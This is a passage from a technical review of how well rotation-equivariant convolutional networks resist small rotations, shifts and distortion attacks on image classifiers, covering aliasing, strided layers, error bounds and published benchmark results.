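| Group | Farthest angle from a group rotation | Group rotations within ±10° | Group rotations within ±30° | Width left to search within ±30° |
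|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 45° | 1 | 1 | 60° |
| C8 | 22.5° | 1 | 1 | 45° |
| C16 | 11.25° | 1 | 3 | 22.5° |

For C4, the only group rotation in either range is the identity. No two angles between −30 and 30 degrees differ by 90, so the guarantee does not relate any of the attacked pictures to each other. If a p4 network does better than an ordinary CNN under this attack, the gain comes from the features it has learned. The shared filters may well have helped it learn better features, but that would have to be tested. C8 also has only the identity within 30 degrees, but it does relate some of the attacked pictures, such as those at −25 and 20 degrees. Within 10 degrees either way, even C16 relates no two pictures.

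Learned features can differ between architectures for reasons unrelated to symmetry. In *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) found that exact p4 networks were more accurate than ordinary CNNs of similar size (72.28% versus 70.09%) on the standard, mostly upright test photographs of CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10. They suggest that the extra computation in a G-CNN might explain some of the improvement.

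### What a rotation does to pixels

Any rotation is within 11.25 degrees of one of a C16 network's angles. A steerable network for continuous rotation covers every angle, but only on the continuous plane. On a pixel grid, even a rotation by 22.5 degrees, which is one of C16's angles, needs interpolation.

Interpolation can destroy information. If a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 is shifted by half a pixel, linear interpolation replaces each value with the average of two neighbours. Every interior value becomes 0.5, and no later layer can recover the alternating pattern. A rotation moves different parts of the picture by different fractions of a pixel, so it blurs some places more than others.

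Resampled transformations also fail to chain as the members of a group should. Start with a single bright pixel in the row 0, 1, 0, 0. Two half-pixel moves to the right give 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, while one whole-pixel move gives 0, 0, 1, 0. Kundu and Kondor measure this discrepancy with a quantity Δ(g). Let I(p, q) be the weight that pixel q receives when interpolation estimates the value at point p. Then

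Δ(g) = sup over p and q of | I(gp, q) − Σ_z I(p, z) I(gz, q) |.

The first term is the original picture's value at the moved point gp. The sum resamples the whole picture under g, then interpolates between the new pixels. For linear interpolation in one dimension, Δ is 0.5 for a half-pixel shift and 0 for a whole-pixel shift. In two dimensions, it is also 0 for quarter turns, but not for 45-degree turns.

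The filters have the same problem. A corner weight of a 3×3 filter is about 1.41 pixels from the centre, so a 45-degree turn moves it to a point straight above, below or beside the centre that is outside the 3×3 grid. *Steerable Partial Differential Operators for Equivariant Neural Networks* (Jenner and Weiler, 2021) uses 5×5 filters in layers with eight rotations to improve equivariance.

Turning a square picture by 45 degrees also pushes its corners, about 17% of its area, out of the frame and leaves an equal area to fill with padding. To measure the effect of rotation alone, Edixhoven and colleagues set everything outside the largest inscribed circle to zero in both training and testing. This removes the corner artefacts but discards about 21% of the picture's area. They also found that padding inside the network strongly affects how well it handles new rotations, but they have no explanation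 for this.

### Aliasing

Interpolation damages the picture before the network receives it, and aliasing creates further errors inside the network. A grid with M pixels along each side can represent waves with at most M/2 cycles across the picture. If a layer produces a finer wave, its samples are identical to those of a coarser one.

Suppose a feature map contains a wave with 12 cycles across its width, and the next layer keeps only 16 samples across that width. Sixteen samples can represent at most 8 cycles, so the wave appears as one with 16 − 12 = 4 cycles. If the picture moves right by 1% of its width, the true wave moves right with it, but the 4-cycle wave moves left by 3%. This breaks equivariance, which requires every part of the feature map to move with the picture.

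Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, turned this into a formula. For a horizontal shift, an aliased feature map has a squared equivariance error proportional to

Σ H_n² (Alias(n) − n)²,

where H_n is the strength of the wave with n cycles and Alias(n) is the number of cycles it appears to have after sampling, with a minus sign if its direction is reversed. Waves below the limit contribute nothing, because for them Alias(n) = n. In the example Alias(12) is −4, so the wave contributes 16² times its squared strength.

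Downsampling causes aliasing by lowering the highest frequency the grid can represent, while nonlinear functions cause it by creating finer waves. Squaring a wave with 6 cycles produces one with 12, which is too many for a 16-pixel grid. ReLU, the usual nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero, which puts a sharp kink in the wave and creates many finer waves. Steerable networks can have this problem too, because the nonlinear function after a convolution may alias even when the convolution's filters are perfect.

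To find where the errors arise, Gruver and colleagues use the Lie derivative. Turn the input by a tiny angle t, compute the features, turn them back by t, subtract the original features and divide by t. The limit as t goes to zero is the rate at which the network departs from equivariance. For class scores, which should not change at all, it is simply the rate at which they change as the picture turns. For a network f made of layers f₁ to f_N, the derivative splits into one term per layer:

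L(f) = Σ_i J_i L(f_i).

Here L(f_i) is the error that layer i introduces, and J_i is the matrix of derivatives of all the later layers, which can magnify or shrink that error. So a small error in an early layer may greatly change the scores.

They applied this to ordinary pretrained networks on 100 ImageNet pictures. In the CNNs, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinear functions. In one 50-layer residual network, each layer contributed nearly the same share of the error for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which is good evidence for a common cause. The networks had no built-in rotation symmetry, so the percentages do not carry over to G-CNNs, although G-CNNs contain the same kinds of layer.

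Gruver and colleagues point out that testing only whole-pixel shifts misses much of this error. The errors of nonlinear functions in particular appear only when the image moves by a fraction of a pixel, and any rotation other than a quarter or half turn causes such shifts almost everywhere in the image.

### Strided layers and quarter turns

A strided layer moves its filter or pooling window several pixels at a time to make the feature map smaller. This can break even the symmetries that fit the grid perfectly. For example, suppose a layer keeps the maximum of each pair in a row of five pixels a, b, c, d, e. It uses (a, b) and (c, d) and skips e. If the row is reversed, it uses (e, d) and (c, b) and skips a, so the two outputs can contain entirely different numbers. A quarter turn has the same effect on a 5×5 feature map.

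Edixhoven and colleagues prove that a layer with input width i, kernel width k and stride s is exactly equivariant to quarter turns only if

(i − k) mod s = 0.

This condition has to hold for every layer of the network. With a 3×3 filter and a stride of 2, a 33-pixel image meets it because 33 − 3 = 30 is even, but a 32-pixel image does not because 32 − 3 = 29 is odd. The effect of this difference was tested by training a small p4 network, with pooling over positions and orientations, to tell a picture from its own quarter turn, which an invariant network cannot do. The network failed on 33-pixel images, as it should, but the same architecture succeeded perfectly on 32-pixel images.

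A network can also learn to use the loophole during ordinary training. As a p4 residual network trained on ImageNet, the equivariance error in its last stage rose above its value at random initialisation. Edixhoven and colleagues report that the network also learned to break its symmetry on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue with no preferred orientation. They then trained exactly and inexactly equivariant versions of the same networks, changing only the input size, and tested them on all four quarter turns of the test images. The table gives the average accuracy over the four turns, in per cent.

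| Dataset | Ordinary CNN | Inexact p4 | Exact p4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.68 | 79.19 | 93.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.62 | 58.82 | 72.28 |
| ImageNet | 48.10 | 60.01 | 72.55 |
| PatchCamelyon | 82.43 | 86.66 | 87.40 |

On upright CIFAR-10 images, the inexact network scored 94.80% and the exact one 93.41%, so someone who tests only upright images would choose the inexact one. But its accuracy averaged 79.19% over all four orientations, which implies about 74.0% on the three rotated ones. An adversary limited to quarter turns could therefore reduce its accuracy to 74% or less, while the exact network would stay at 93.41%. The difference comes from the input size, so attack results on a "p4 network" are hard to interpret without knowing its strides and image sizes.

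### Strided layers and whole-pixel shifts

Equivariance to shifts weakens in the same way. A layer that keeps every second pixel of the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 outputs 0, 0, 0, but if the row moves by one pixel, it outputs 1, 1, 1. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) trace the sensitivity of CNNs to small shifts to architectures that ignore the sampling theorem, which limits the frequencies a grid can represent. Augmentation did not solve the problem, because the networks learned to be invariant only for images very similar to typical training images.

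The textbook remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before subsampling it, which removes frequencies too high for the coarser grid to represent. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) adds such a filter before each subsampling step, so shifting the input affects the output relatively little. Gruver and colleagues found that this blur lowered a residual network's shift error by less than a better training recipe, a larger model or a larger dataset could. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) argue in *Alias-Free Convnets* that no earlier anti-aliasing method removes aliasing completely. Their own design treats the nonlinear layers as well as the downsampling. It uses polynomials as the nonlinear functions because applying a polynomial to a band-limited signal creates only a limited number of new frequencies.

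Other designs change how the layer subsamples. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, use the feature map's content to choose which grid of pixels to keep, so the choice moves with the picture. This gives perfect shift invariance without any blur. They tested it with circular shifts, in which content that leaves one edge comes back at the other, to separate the effect of subsampling from that of the borders. An adversary's shifts do not wrap around in this way. Xu, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Group Equivariant Subsampling*, extend exact subsampling to rotations, mainly for networks that compress and reconstruct images. Edixhoven and colleagues point out that this takes additional computation, whereas changing the input size by a pixel adds almost none, and that its effect on classification is untested.

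### Two bounds on the error

Kundu and Kondor bound the error of one steerable layer on a pixel grid. Transform the feature map f by a rotation R and a shift t, apply the layer's filter, and undo the transformation. The result differs from the layer's output on the original feature map, at any pixel, by at most

C (Δ(t, R) + Δ(R) + n^(−α)) Σ_y ‖f(y)‖.

The first Δ comes from resampling the whole feature map, and the second from interpolating the patches the filter is applied to. The third term comes from replacing an integral over angles with n sample points around each ring of the filter. The exponent α describes how smooth the interpolation is. For nearest-neighbour interpolation α is 0, so adding sample points does not reduce the term. For linear interpolation α is 1, so doubling n halves the term.

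The theorem assumes that the weights have a common upper limit. It also assumes that the interpolation weights are bounded, satisfy the smoothness condition, and do not depend on where in the grid a point lies. The constant C depends on the filter's radius, the number of dimensions, the interpolation method and the common limit on the weights.

At quarter turns, both Δ terms are zero. If n is also a multiple of four, the sample points map onto each other, and a separate result in the same paper shows that the filter is then exactly steerable. At 30 degrees, the Δ terms do not shrink as n grows, so a finer angular design inside the filter cannot remove the error from resampling the image.

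The bound is not much use as a robustness certificate. It applies to a single linear layer, without the nonlinear functions and subsampling that cause aliasing. Kundu and Kondor also do not calculate C. The bound multiplies the error at each pixel by the total size of the features over the whole picture, although a small filter covers only a small patch.

A bound for a whole network exists if one ignores the pixels. Gao, Lin and Zhu (2021), in *Deformation Robust Roto-Scale-Translation Equivariant CNNs*, treat an imperfect rotation as an exact one combined with a small smooth distortion τ, which displaces each point u of the picture by τ(u). For a network with L layers and no change of scale, the resulting equivariance error is at most

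2 (4L |∇τ| + 2^(−j) |τ|) ‖x‖,

where |τ| is the largest displacement, |∇τ| is the largest local stretching and j sets the filter size in the last layer. The proof requires |∇τ| < 1/5, a limit on the filter weights, and nonlinear functions that never increase the difference between two inputs. With six layers and |∇τ| = 0.05, the first part alone is 2.4 times the size of the input, so the bound says very little. To bring that part down to 10% of the input's size, |∇τ| would have to be about 0.002. The theorem does show which quantities matter, and it motivates filters made of smooth, low-frequency patterns. But blending neighbouring pixel values is not a smooth distortion of a continuous image, so it leaves interpolation out.

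### Measured errors

In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) directly measured the equivariance error of a steerable layer on 256 MNIST images. They divided the size of f(gx) − ρ(g)f(x) by the size of ρ(g)f(x), so an error of 0.1 means the features are off by 10%. They do not state the group for this test, but a neighbouring test of a steerable layer used C16.

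| Condition | Relative equivariance error |
|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 0.000 |
| 114.6° | 0.134 |
| 114.6°, then keeping only some of the pixels | 0.217 |
| 114.6°, with a blur before the subsampling | 0.153 |

The first two rows show the error that arises when a rotation moves pixels off the grid. Subsampling without a blur then raised the error by 62%. Blurring first, as an anti-aliasing step, removed about four fifths of that increase but did not reduce the error of 0.134 that was present before subsampling. These figures are for one angle, and an adversary may find a worse one.

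Jenner and Weiler measured a much smaller relative error than the first study for randomly initialised C16 layers, about 0.000005, compared with 0.033 for ordinary convolutions. To keep the damage from rotating a digital image out of the measurement, they rotated a large image and only then scaled it down to the layer's input size. They also scaled the features down before comparing them. The two studies normalise and process their features differently, but their errors differ by a factor of more than 10,000, which suggests that most of the error in the first study comes from rotating small pictures rather than from the filters.

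The relevant measurement depends on the threat. The attacks in the literature rotate a 28- or 32-pixel image by interpolation, as Schlesinger and colleagues do. Physically turning a camera samples the scene again at the new angle, which is closer to Jenner and Weiler's procedure. A network could therefore be less robust to the software attack than to the real rotation the attack is meant to represent.

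The result also depends on the error measure. Schlesinger and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a further measure, which compares the pattern of similarities between images before and after the rotation, with 1 as a perfect match. In a sweep over all angles, 1 − CKA peaked at 0.51 for a network without rotation symmetry and at only 0.04 for C16, so finer groups do leave smaller gaps. But in the subsampling test, CKA stayed at about 0.999 throughout and showed neither the damage nor the repair, even when the layer's features were off by 13% to 22%. The Lie derivative measure of Gruver and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because it gives large errors for steerable networks that are exactly equivariant. It accounts only for the rotation of hidden features in space, whereas in a steerable network a rotation also mixes the channels.

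### From feature error to wrong label

These errors cause a misclassification only if they change the scores enough for another class to overtake the correct one. Whether that happens depends on the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the second-highest.

Suppose that rotating an image changes each class score by at most e. The highest score can fall by e while another rises by e, so the margin between the highest score and the next shrinks by at most 2e. If the margin is greater than 2e, the label cannot change. If it is smaller, the label may or may not change, since both scores might fall by the same amount. Multiplying all scores by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies both e and the margin by ten.

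A finer group could reduce the margin an image needs. Suppose the scores never change faster than r per degree as the picture turns. If a CN network is exactly invariant at its group rotations, every angle is within 180/N degrees of one of them, so no score changes by more than 180r/N and a margin above 360r/N is enough. With r = 0.02, that threshold is 1.8 for C4, 0.9 for C8 and 0.45 for C16. On pixels, C8 and C16 are inexact at most of their own rotations, so the error there has to be added to the 180r/N bound. A finer group also may not help an image if training makes r larger.

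A hypothetical digit classifier is exactly C4-invariant, so testing it at nine angles from 0 to 80 degrees covers all 36 angles spaced 10 degrees apart. It gives an upright 4 a score of 3.0 for "4" and 2.6 for "9", a margin of 0.4. At seven of the other eight angles, no score changes by more than 0.05. But at 40 degrees, the score for "4" falls to 2.7 and the score for "9" rises to 2.9, so the classifier gets the digit wrong.

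The condition depends on the largest score change over all angles, which is 0.3. Twice that is 0.6, more than the margin of 0.4, so the image fails the condition. Averaging would make the image look safe, because the largest score change at each angle, averaged over the nine angles, is at most (0 + 7 × 0.05 + 0.3)/9, or about 0.07, and twice that is only 0.14. Another image with a margin of 3 would keep its label under the same score changes.

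If 150 of 1,000 test images behave like the first image and the other 850 have large margins and never fail, average-case accuracy is 98.3% but worst-case accuracy is 85%, even though the classifier is exactly invariant to quarter turns.

A relative feature error such as 0.134 cannot be put into this condition directly. Later layers may magnify or shrink the error before it reaches the scores, and the figure summarizes many images, whereas the adversary needs only one bad angle for each image. Gruver and colleagues' measure has the same limitation, since it averages squared rates of change over images and covers only tiny rotations of the original picture. It can be low even if the scores of a few images change rapidly near 40 degrees.

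## How do equivariant networks fare against small rotations, shifts and smooth distortions?

Two studies have attacked equivariant networks with combinations of small rotations and shifts. Dumont and colleagues used angles of up to 10 degrees and reported the average attack success rate. Yang and colleagues used angles of up to 30 degrees and counted an image as correct only if the network classified every transformed version correctly. Neither range includes a quarter turn, so any advantage of a p4 or p4m network must come from the features it has learned.

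### Attacks within ten degrees

Dumont and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST: an ordinary CNN, a Harmonic Network and a G-CNN. Each had seven layers of 5×5 filters and about 34,000 parameters. On CIFAR-10 they compared a 44-layer residual network (ResNet-44) with a G-CNN version of it, G-ResNet, each with 2.6 million parameters. They could not get competitive accuracy from a Harmonic Network on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they used two pretrained networks, an 18-layer residual network and its Oriented Response version, OR-ResNet-18.

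The attacks rotated each image by up to 10 degrees, in one-degree steps, and shifted it by up to 3 pixels along each axis. Three pixels is about a tenth of the width of an MNIST image but only about 1% of the width of a 256-pixel ImageNet image, so the ImageNet attack is much milder. The tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also included the smooth-distortion attack stAdv, run nine times per image, once for each wrong class. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, excluding images that the network misclassified before any attack.

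| Dataset and network | Error on original images | Rotations and shifts | Rotations only | Shifts only | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN | 0.68 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 92.6 |
| MNIST, Harmonic Network | 0.69 | 20.5 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 77.7 |
| MNIST, G-CNN | 0.55 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-44 | 8.9 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 88.8 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, G-ResNet | 6.1 | 70.1 | 52.1 | 66.5 | 83.1 |
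| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 30.6 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 3.4 | – |
| ImageNet, OR-ResNet-18 | 28.9 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.3 | – |

The G-CNNs did better than the ordinary networks against every rotation and shift attack. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of rotation-only attacks fell by a third, from 77.9% to 52.1%. The ImageNet result is weaker, as OR-ResNet-18 was slightly more robust to rotations but slightly less robust to shifts. Dumont and colleagues describe its advantage against combined attacks as a 19% drop, but a drop from 6.8% to 5.7% is 16%, or 1.1 percentage points.

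The Harmonic Network did surprisingly badly. It is the only one of these designs with a guarantee for every angle, at least on the continuous plane, but pure rotations fooled it four times as often as the ordinary CNN, and shifts nearly seven times as often (17.6% against 2.6%). Its failures were less correlated with the size of the angle (0.12 against 0.28 for the CNN), so larger angles do not explain most of them. Dumont and colleagues do not explain the weakness to shifts. A Harmonic Network's convolutions are as equivariant to shifts as ordinary ones, so the cause probably lies elsewhere, such as in subsampling, at the image borders or in the step from features to scores. To make the comparison fair, Dumont and colleagues also removed architecture-specific features where they could, and a Harmonic Network with its original design might have done better.

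### An average over the grid

These success rates are averages over all the transformations tried, not worst-case rates. In the table, shifts alone fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network 88.8% of the time, and the combined attacks 88.4%. The combined attacks include every pure shift (the combinations with an angle of zero), so their rate could not be lower if an image counted as fooled whenever any attack in the set worked.

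Average failure rates don't determine worst-case accuracy. If the shifts were in whole pixels, each image had 7 × 7 × 21 = 1,029 transformations, so the G-CNN's 3.4% failure rate on MNIST means about 35 failures per image on average. If every image had 35 failures, worst-case accuracy would be zero. The ordinary CNN's 6.2% could in principle come from a small group of images that fail under almost every transformation, in which case its worst-case accuracy would be about 93%. Such an extreme reversal is unlikely, because the failure rates for individual images had similar, smoothly falling distributions in the two networks. But worst-case accuracy depends on how many images have no failures at all, and Dumont and colleagues don't report that number.

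Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy, so the reported figures set an upper limit on it. At least 70.1% of the CIFAR-10 images that G-ResNet classified correctly were vulnerable to some combination of a small rotation and a small shift. Its worst-case accuracy was therefore at most 0.299 × 93.9%, or 28.1%. The limit for the ordinary network was 10.2%, based on the rate for shifts alone. G-ResNet was not robust to these changes, though it may have been more robust than the ordinary network.

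### Only birds resisted

Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the attacks' success rates for individual images clustered at two extremes, and every bird image had a rate between 0 and 0.2. Dumont and colleagues conclude that the network had learned features that hardly change under the attacks, but only for the bird class.

A simpler possible explanation, which they do not discuss, is that the network classified almost every transformed image as a bird. The attacks would then succeed on nearly every image except those of birds. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so the average success rate would be close to 90%. The reported rates are 88.4% for combined attacks and 88.8% for shifts, though the 77.9% for pure rotations fits less well. The correlation between success and angle was only 0.07, which also fits a network that fails after any change to the image. This explanation is an inference,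 and checking it would require knowing which wrong classes the network predicted.

The failure rate of Dumont and colleagues' network is suspiciously high in any case. A single random transformation, with angles up to 30 degrees, made Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network misclassify between 34% and 42% of the images it had got right. Dumont and colleagues' network failed more than twice as often within a third of that angular range. The contrast is sharper for shifts alone, since Engstrom and colleagues' network classified 66.2% of images correctly under every shift on their grid.

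Differences in training could explain part of this. Dumont and colleagues followed the training procedure from Cohen and Welling's original G-CNN paper and do not say whether the training images included shifted copies. They may also have prepared the training images differently from the attacked ones, although they found no significant difference between padding with black and padding by repeating the edge pixels. If such a mismatch affected both networks, the 18-point gap would partly reflect how each network reacts to the mismatch rather than to rotation. The MNIST results are easier to believe, but the G-CNN's advantage there is only 2.8 points.

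### Smooth distortions

On MNIST, stAdv succeeded less often against the G-CNN (80.1%) and the Harmonic Network (77.7%) than against the ordinary CNN (92.6%). Dumont and colleagues suggest that the Harmonic Network benefits from its equivariance to local rotations of any angle. A smooth distortion rotates different patches of an image by different small amounts, so a network whose filters respond predictably to rotated patches might be harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, however, stAdv succeeded about equally often against the ordinary network (83.4%) and G-ResNet (83.1%).

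These rates are also averages, taken over the nine wrong classes that the attack aimed for. A rate of 80.1% means that the attack reached about seven of the nine targets per image on average. It could still have fooled the G-CNN on every digit, since an attacker who wants any wrong answer needs only one target to work. Dumont and colleagues don't report displacement sizes, so readers can't tell whether the equivariant networks needed larger distortions before they failed. They wrote their own version of the attack because no public one existed.

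When an image is distorted but not rotated, the distortion theorem of Gao and colleagues limits how far a small distortion can move the features, and a larger rotation group does not tighten that limit. The stability comes from constraints on the filters rather than from rotation symmetry. The theorem's guarantee does not cover the networks that Dumont and colleagues attacked, because their filters were not constrained in this way. The stAdv attack can also exceed the theorem's limit on local stretching.

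Dumont and colleagues also attacked pixel values with FGSM and DeepFool, which looks for a very small change to an image that changes its predicted class. Both attacks fooled the classifiers completely in almost every case, and equivariant architectures gave no significant extra protection.

### The worst of 775 transformations

Yang and colleagues reported grid accuracy, which Dumont and colleagues had left out, on the standard grid of 775 rotations and shifts. They compared an equivariant network, a 44-layer p4m residual network, with an ordinary 32-layer one (ResNet-32) on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. On SVHN they also tested an Equivariant Transformer and a Spatial Transformer, which estimate a transformation and undo it before classifying.

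They trained two versions of each network. For the first, they applied only random mirror flips and shifts of up to 4 pixels to the training images. For the second, they added random rotations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, original | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 92.11 | 9.52 | 95.48 | 18.85 |
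| p4m ResNet-44 | 93.39 | 16.85 | 96.07 | 25.12 |
| Equivariant Transformer | – | – | 95.53 | 13.15 |
| Spatial Transformer | – | – | 95.61 | 36.68 |
| ResNet-32, with rotations | 89.93 | 58.29 | 93.97 | 82.60 |
| p4m ResNet-44, with rotations | 93.08 | 71.64 | 95.05 | 84.90 |
| Equivariant Transformer, with rotations | – | – | 95.57 | 84.21 |
| Spatial Transformer, with rotations | – | – | 95.55 | 79.28 |

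Without rotations in training, no architecture came close to being robust. The p4m network's grid accuracy was 7.3 points higher than the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 points higher on SVHN. Training on rotated images raised the ordinary network's grid accuracy far more, by 48.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 63.8 on SVHN. The p4m network's advantage on CIFAR-10 is also about as large as the difference between two research groups' ordinary networks. With the same ranges of angles and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network scored 2.8%, 6.7 points below Yang and colleagues' ResNet-32.

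After both networks were trained on rotations, the p4m network's grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.4 points higher than the ordinary network's, so it failed on about a third fewer images. Adding rotations to the training set lowered accuracy on the original images by 2.2 points for the ordinary network and only 0.3 for the p4m network. On SVHN, however, the p4m network's lead in grid accuracy was only 2.3 points.

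The CIFAR-10 result is the best evidence in either study that a G-CNN can be more robust to small rotations and shifts. The C4 guarantee does not apply in this range, so exact symmetry cannot be the direct reason. Shared filters may have let the p4m network learn more from each rotated training image, and its 12 extra layers could also have helped.

### Estimating the rotation and undoing it

The two transformer networks (unrelated to attention-based transformers) did not rank as their guarantees would suggest. Without rotations in training, the Equivariant Transformer, whose angle estimate is self-consistent by construction, had the lowest grid accuracy on SVHN, at 13.15%. The Spatial Transformer, which has no such guarantee, had the highest, at 36.68%. With rotations in training, the order reversed, and the Spatial Transformer fell below the ordinary ResNet-32. Yang and colleagues don't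 explain either result. The attack shifts pictures as well as rotating them, which moves the digit away from the point around which a rotation estimator turns it. This may account for some of the Equivariant Transformer's failures. The researchers could not train either network beyond 86% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they report no grid results there.

They also built a two-stage version of the Spatial Transformer. One ResNet-32 was trained on the true angles and shifts of transformed pictures to predict these values. The classifier was the ordinary ResNet-32 already trained on rotations. The best version reached a grid accuracy of 84.3% on CIFAR-10, the highest in the paper.

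Yang and colleagues got that number by subtracting the predicted angle and shift from the attacker's and applying only the remainder to the original picture. A real classifier can't do this because it receives only the attacked picture, not the attacker's settings. It would have to transform the attacked picture a second time, which adds more empty border. When they tested that version, grid accuracy was 44.9% with an estimator trained on black padding and 42.8% with one trained on mirrored padding, compared with 58.3% for the same classifier with no estimator. Undoing the transformation this way also reduced grid accuracy on SVHN, from 82.6% to 64.9% or 59.7%.

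### Training an ordinary network to give constant answers

Yang and colleagues' main proposal leaves the architecture alone and changes the loss. For an image x with label y, training minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ R(f, x, y),

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, R is a penalty for giving different outputs to x and to a transformed copy x′, and λ sets the penalty's weight. One choice of R is the squared distance between the two sets of scores. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

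Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "dog" 10% for an upright picture of a cat, but 60% and 40% when the picture is rotated by 20 degrees. Accuracy does not change, because "cat" is the top answer both times. The KL penalty is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31, so training pushes the two outputs closer together. Adversarial training, by contrast, only minimizes the loss on the transformed picture. The classification loss is still needed, because the penalty is zero whenever the two outputs match, even if both are wrong.

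The transformed copy can be random, the worst of ten random copies, or the result of five steps of gradient ascent on the angle and shifts. The table gives results for the ordinary ResNet-32.

| Training | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, original | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random copy | 89.93 | 58.29 | 93.97 | 82.60 |
| Random copy, KL penalty | 89.19 | 73.32 | 96.16 | 90.69 |
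| Worst of ten | 91.78 | 70.97 | 96.03 | 90.35 |
| Worst of ten, KL penalty | 90.31 | 76.61 | 96.13 | 92.71 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 89.82 | 78.79 | 96.14 | 92.42 |

Adding the penalty to random copies raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15 points, without a search for bad transformations. This beat both adversarial training without the penalty and the p4m network trained on rotations (71.64%). With the search added, the ordinary network was about 7 points ahead of the p4m network. On SVHN, it was nearly 8 points ahead and was also more accurate on the original images.

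Yang and colleagues conclude that regularised training matches or outperforms specialised architectures. Their results for grid accuracy support this, but on the original CIFAR-10 images the p4m network was about 3 points better than any regularised network in the table, so someone who cares about both measures would have to choose. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues also report adversarial training on a mixture of original and worst-of-ten images. It gave the ordinary network 93.4% on the original CIFAR-10 images and 68.1% on the grid, compared with 93.1% and 71.6% for the p4m network. Training alone can therefore bring an ordinary network close to the p4m network on both measures, but it requires searching for bad transformations at every step.

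### When robustness costs no ordinary accuracy

Yang and colleagues also prove when spatial robustness and ordinary accuracy need not conflict. They divide all images into transformation sets. Each set contains the versions of one picture that occur in the data, such as the same digit at slightly different angles. If G(x) is the set that contains x, the worst-case loss of a classifier f is

L_rob(f) = E[ max over x′ in G(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ].

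Their first theorem is that if the allowed functions f include every function that is constant on these sets, every minimiser of the worst-case loss is constant on them. Suppose f gives one set of scores to the upright version of a digit and another to the tilted version. The adversary can swap either version for the other, so the worst-case loss on the digit is at least the larger of the losses from the two answers. Giving both versions the single best answer produces no higher loss. So minimising the *ordinary* loss among invariant functions also minimises the worst-case loss, which justifies penalising changes in the output.

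The second theorem adds the condition that an image's label depends only on which transformation set the image belongs to, not on which version in the set it is. Tilting a house-number digit by 20 degrees meets this condition because it is still the same digit, but including half turns would violate it because they can turn a 6 into a 9. Under this condition, the best worst-case classifier is also the best ordinary classifier. If every version in each set also occurs in the data and the loss meets a further technical condition, every optimal ordinary classifier must be invariant.

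Yang and colleagues define the sets through the data, because letting each set contain every rotation within 30 degrees of an image would make the sets overlap. An image at 20 degrees would have its own range reaching to 50 degrees, and a classifier that was constant on all these overlapping ranges would have to be constant over the full turn. In practice nobody knows where in its set an image lies, so they train by searching a fixed range around each image and minimising an upper bound on the loss in the theorem.

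The theorem describes the limit of infinite data and assumes that each grid of pixels corresponds to exactly one continuous picture, which interpolation violates. The results on SVHN, where the digits naturally vary in orientation, are consistent with the theorem. The regularised networks scored at least 96.1% on the original SVHN images, against 95.5% for standard training. On CIFAR-10 they scored about 2 to 3 points lower than standard training. Tilting a photograph slightly does not change its label, so the theorem's condition on labels should hold there too, and the loss probably comes from limited data and imperfect training. The theorem's argument does not extend to attacks that change pixel values, because the allowed changes around different images overlap and so do not divide the images into separate sets.

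### Depth, tuning and the finer grid

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Dumont and colleagues tested a matched pair of networks with a worst-case measure, which weakens the comparison between architecture and training. Yang and colleagues' p4m network had 44 layers and their ordinary one 32, and they did not run a 44-layer ordinary network. Dumont and colleagues matched depth and number of parameters on CIFAR-10, but their measure was an average and their baseline behaved oddly.

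Yang and colleagues also chose λ, the penalty's weight, by grid accuracy on the same test set they used for the final score. This biases the results in favour of the regularised networks, though probably only slightly. Those networks beat the unregularised ones over a wide range of λ, and tuning one number cannot easily produce a gain of 15 points. The bias matters more for a comparison such as 73.3% against 71.6%, where the p4m network had no comparable tuning.

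The finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than one point on SVHN for the networks Yang and colleagues tested, but none of those networks were equivariant. The p4m network's lead of 13.4 points on CIFAR-10 would almost certainly remain under a finer grid, but its lead of 2.3 points on SVHN might not.

The range of architectures is also narrow, since the only G-CNN used p4m. A C16 network, whose group includes rotations within the 30-degree range, would test the benefit of built-in symmetry more directly. Yang and colleagues also left training the p4m network with their own penalty to future work. If the two gains added up even partly, a regularised p4m network might beat everything in their tables. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper asked why they had not used larger datasets such as ImageNet, and warned that SVHN and CIFAR-10 are specialised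 enough to bias the results.

### Later tests

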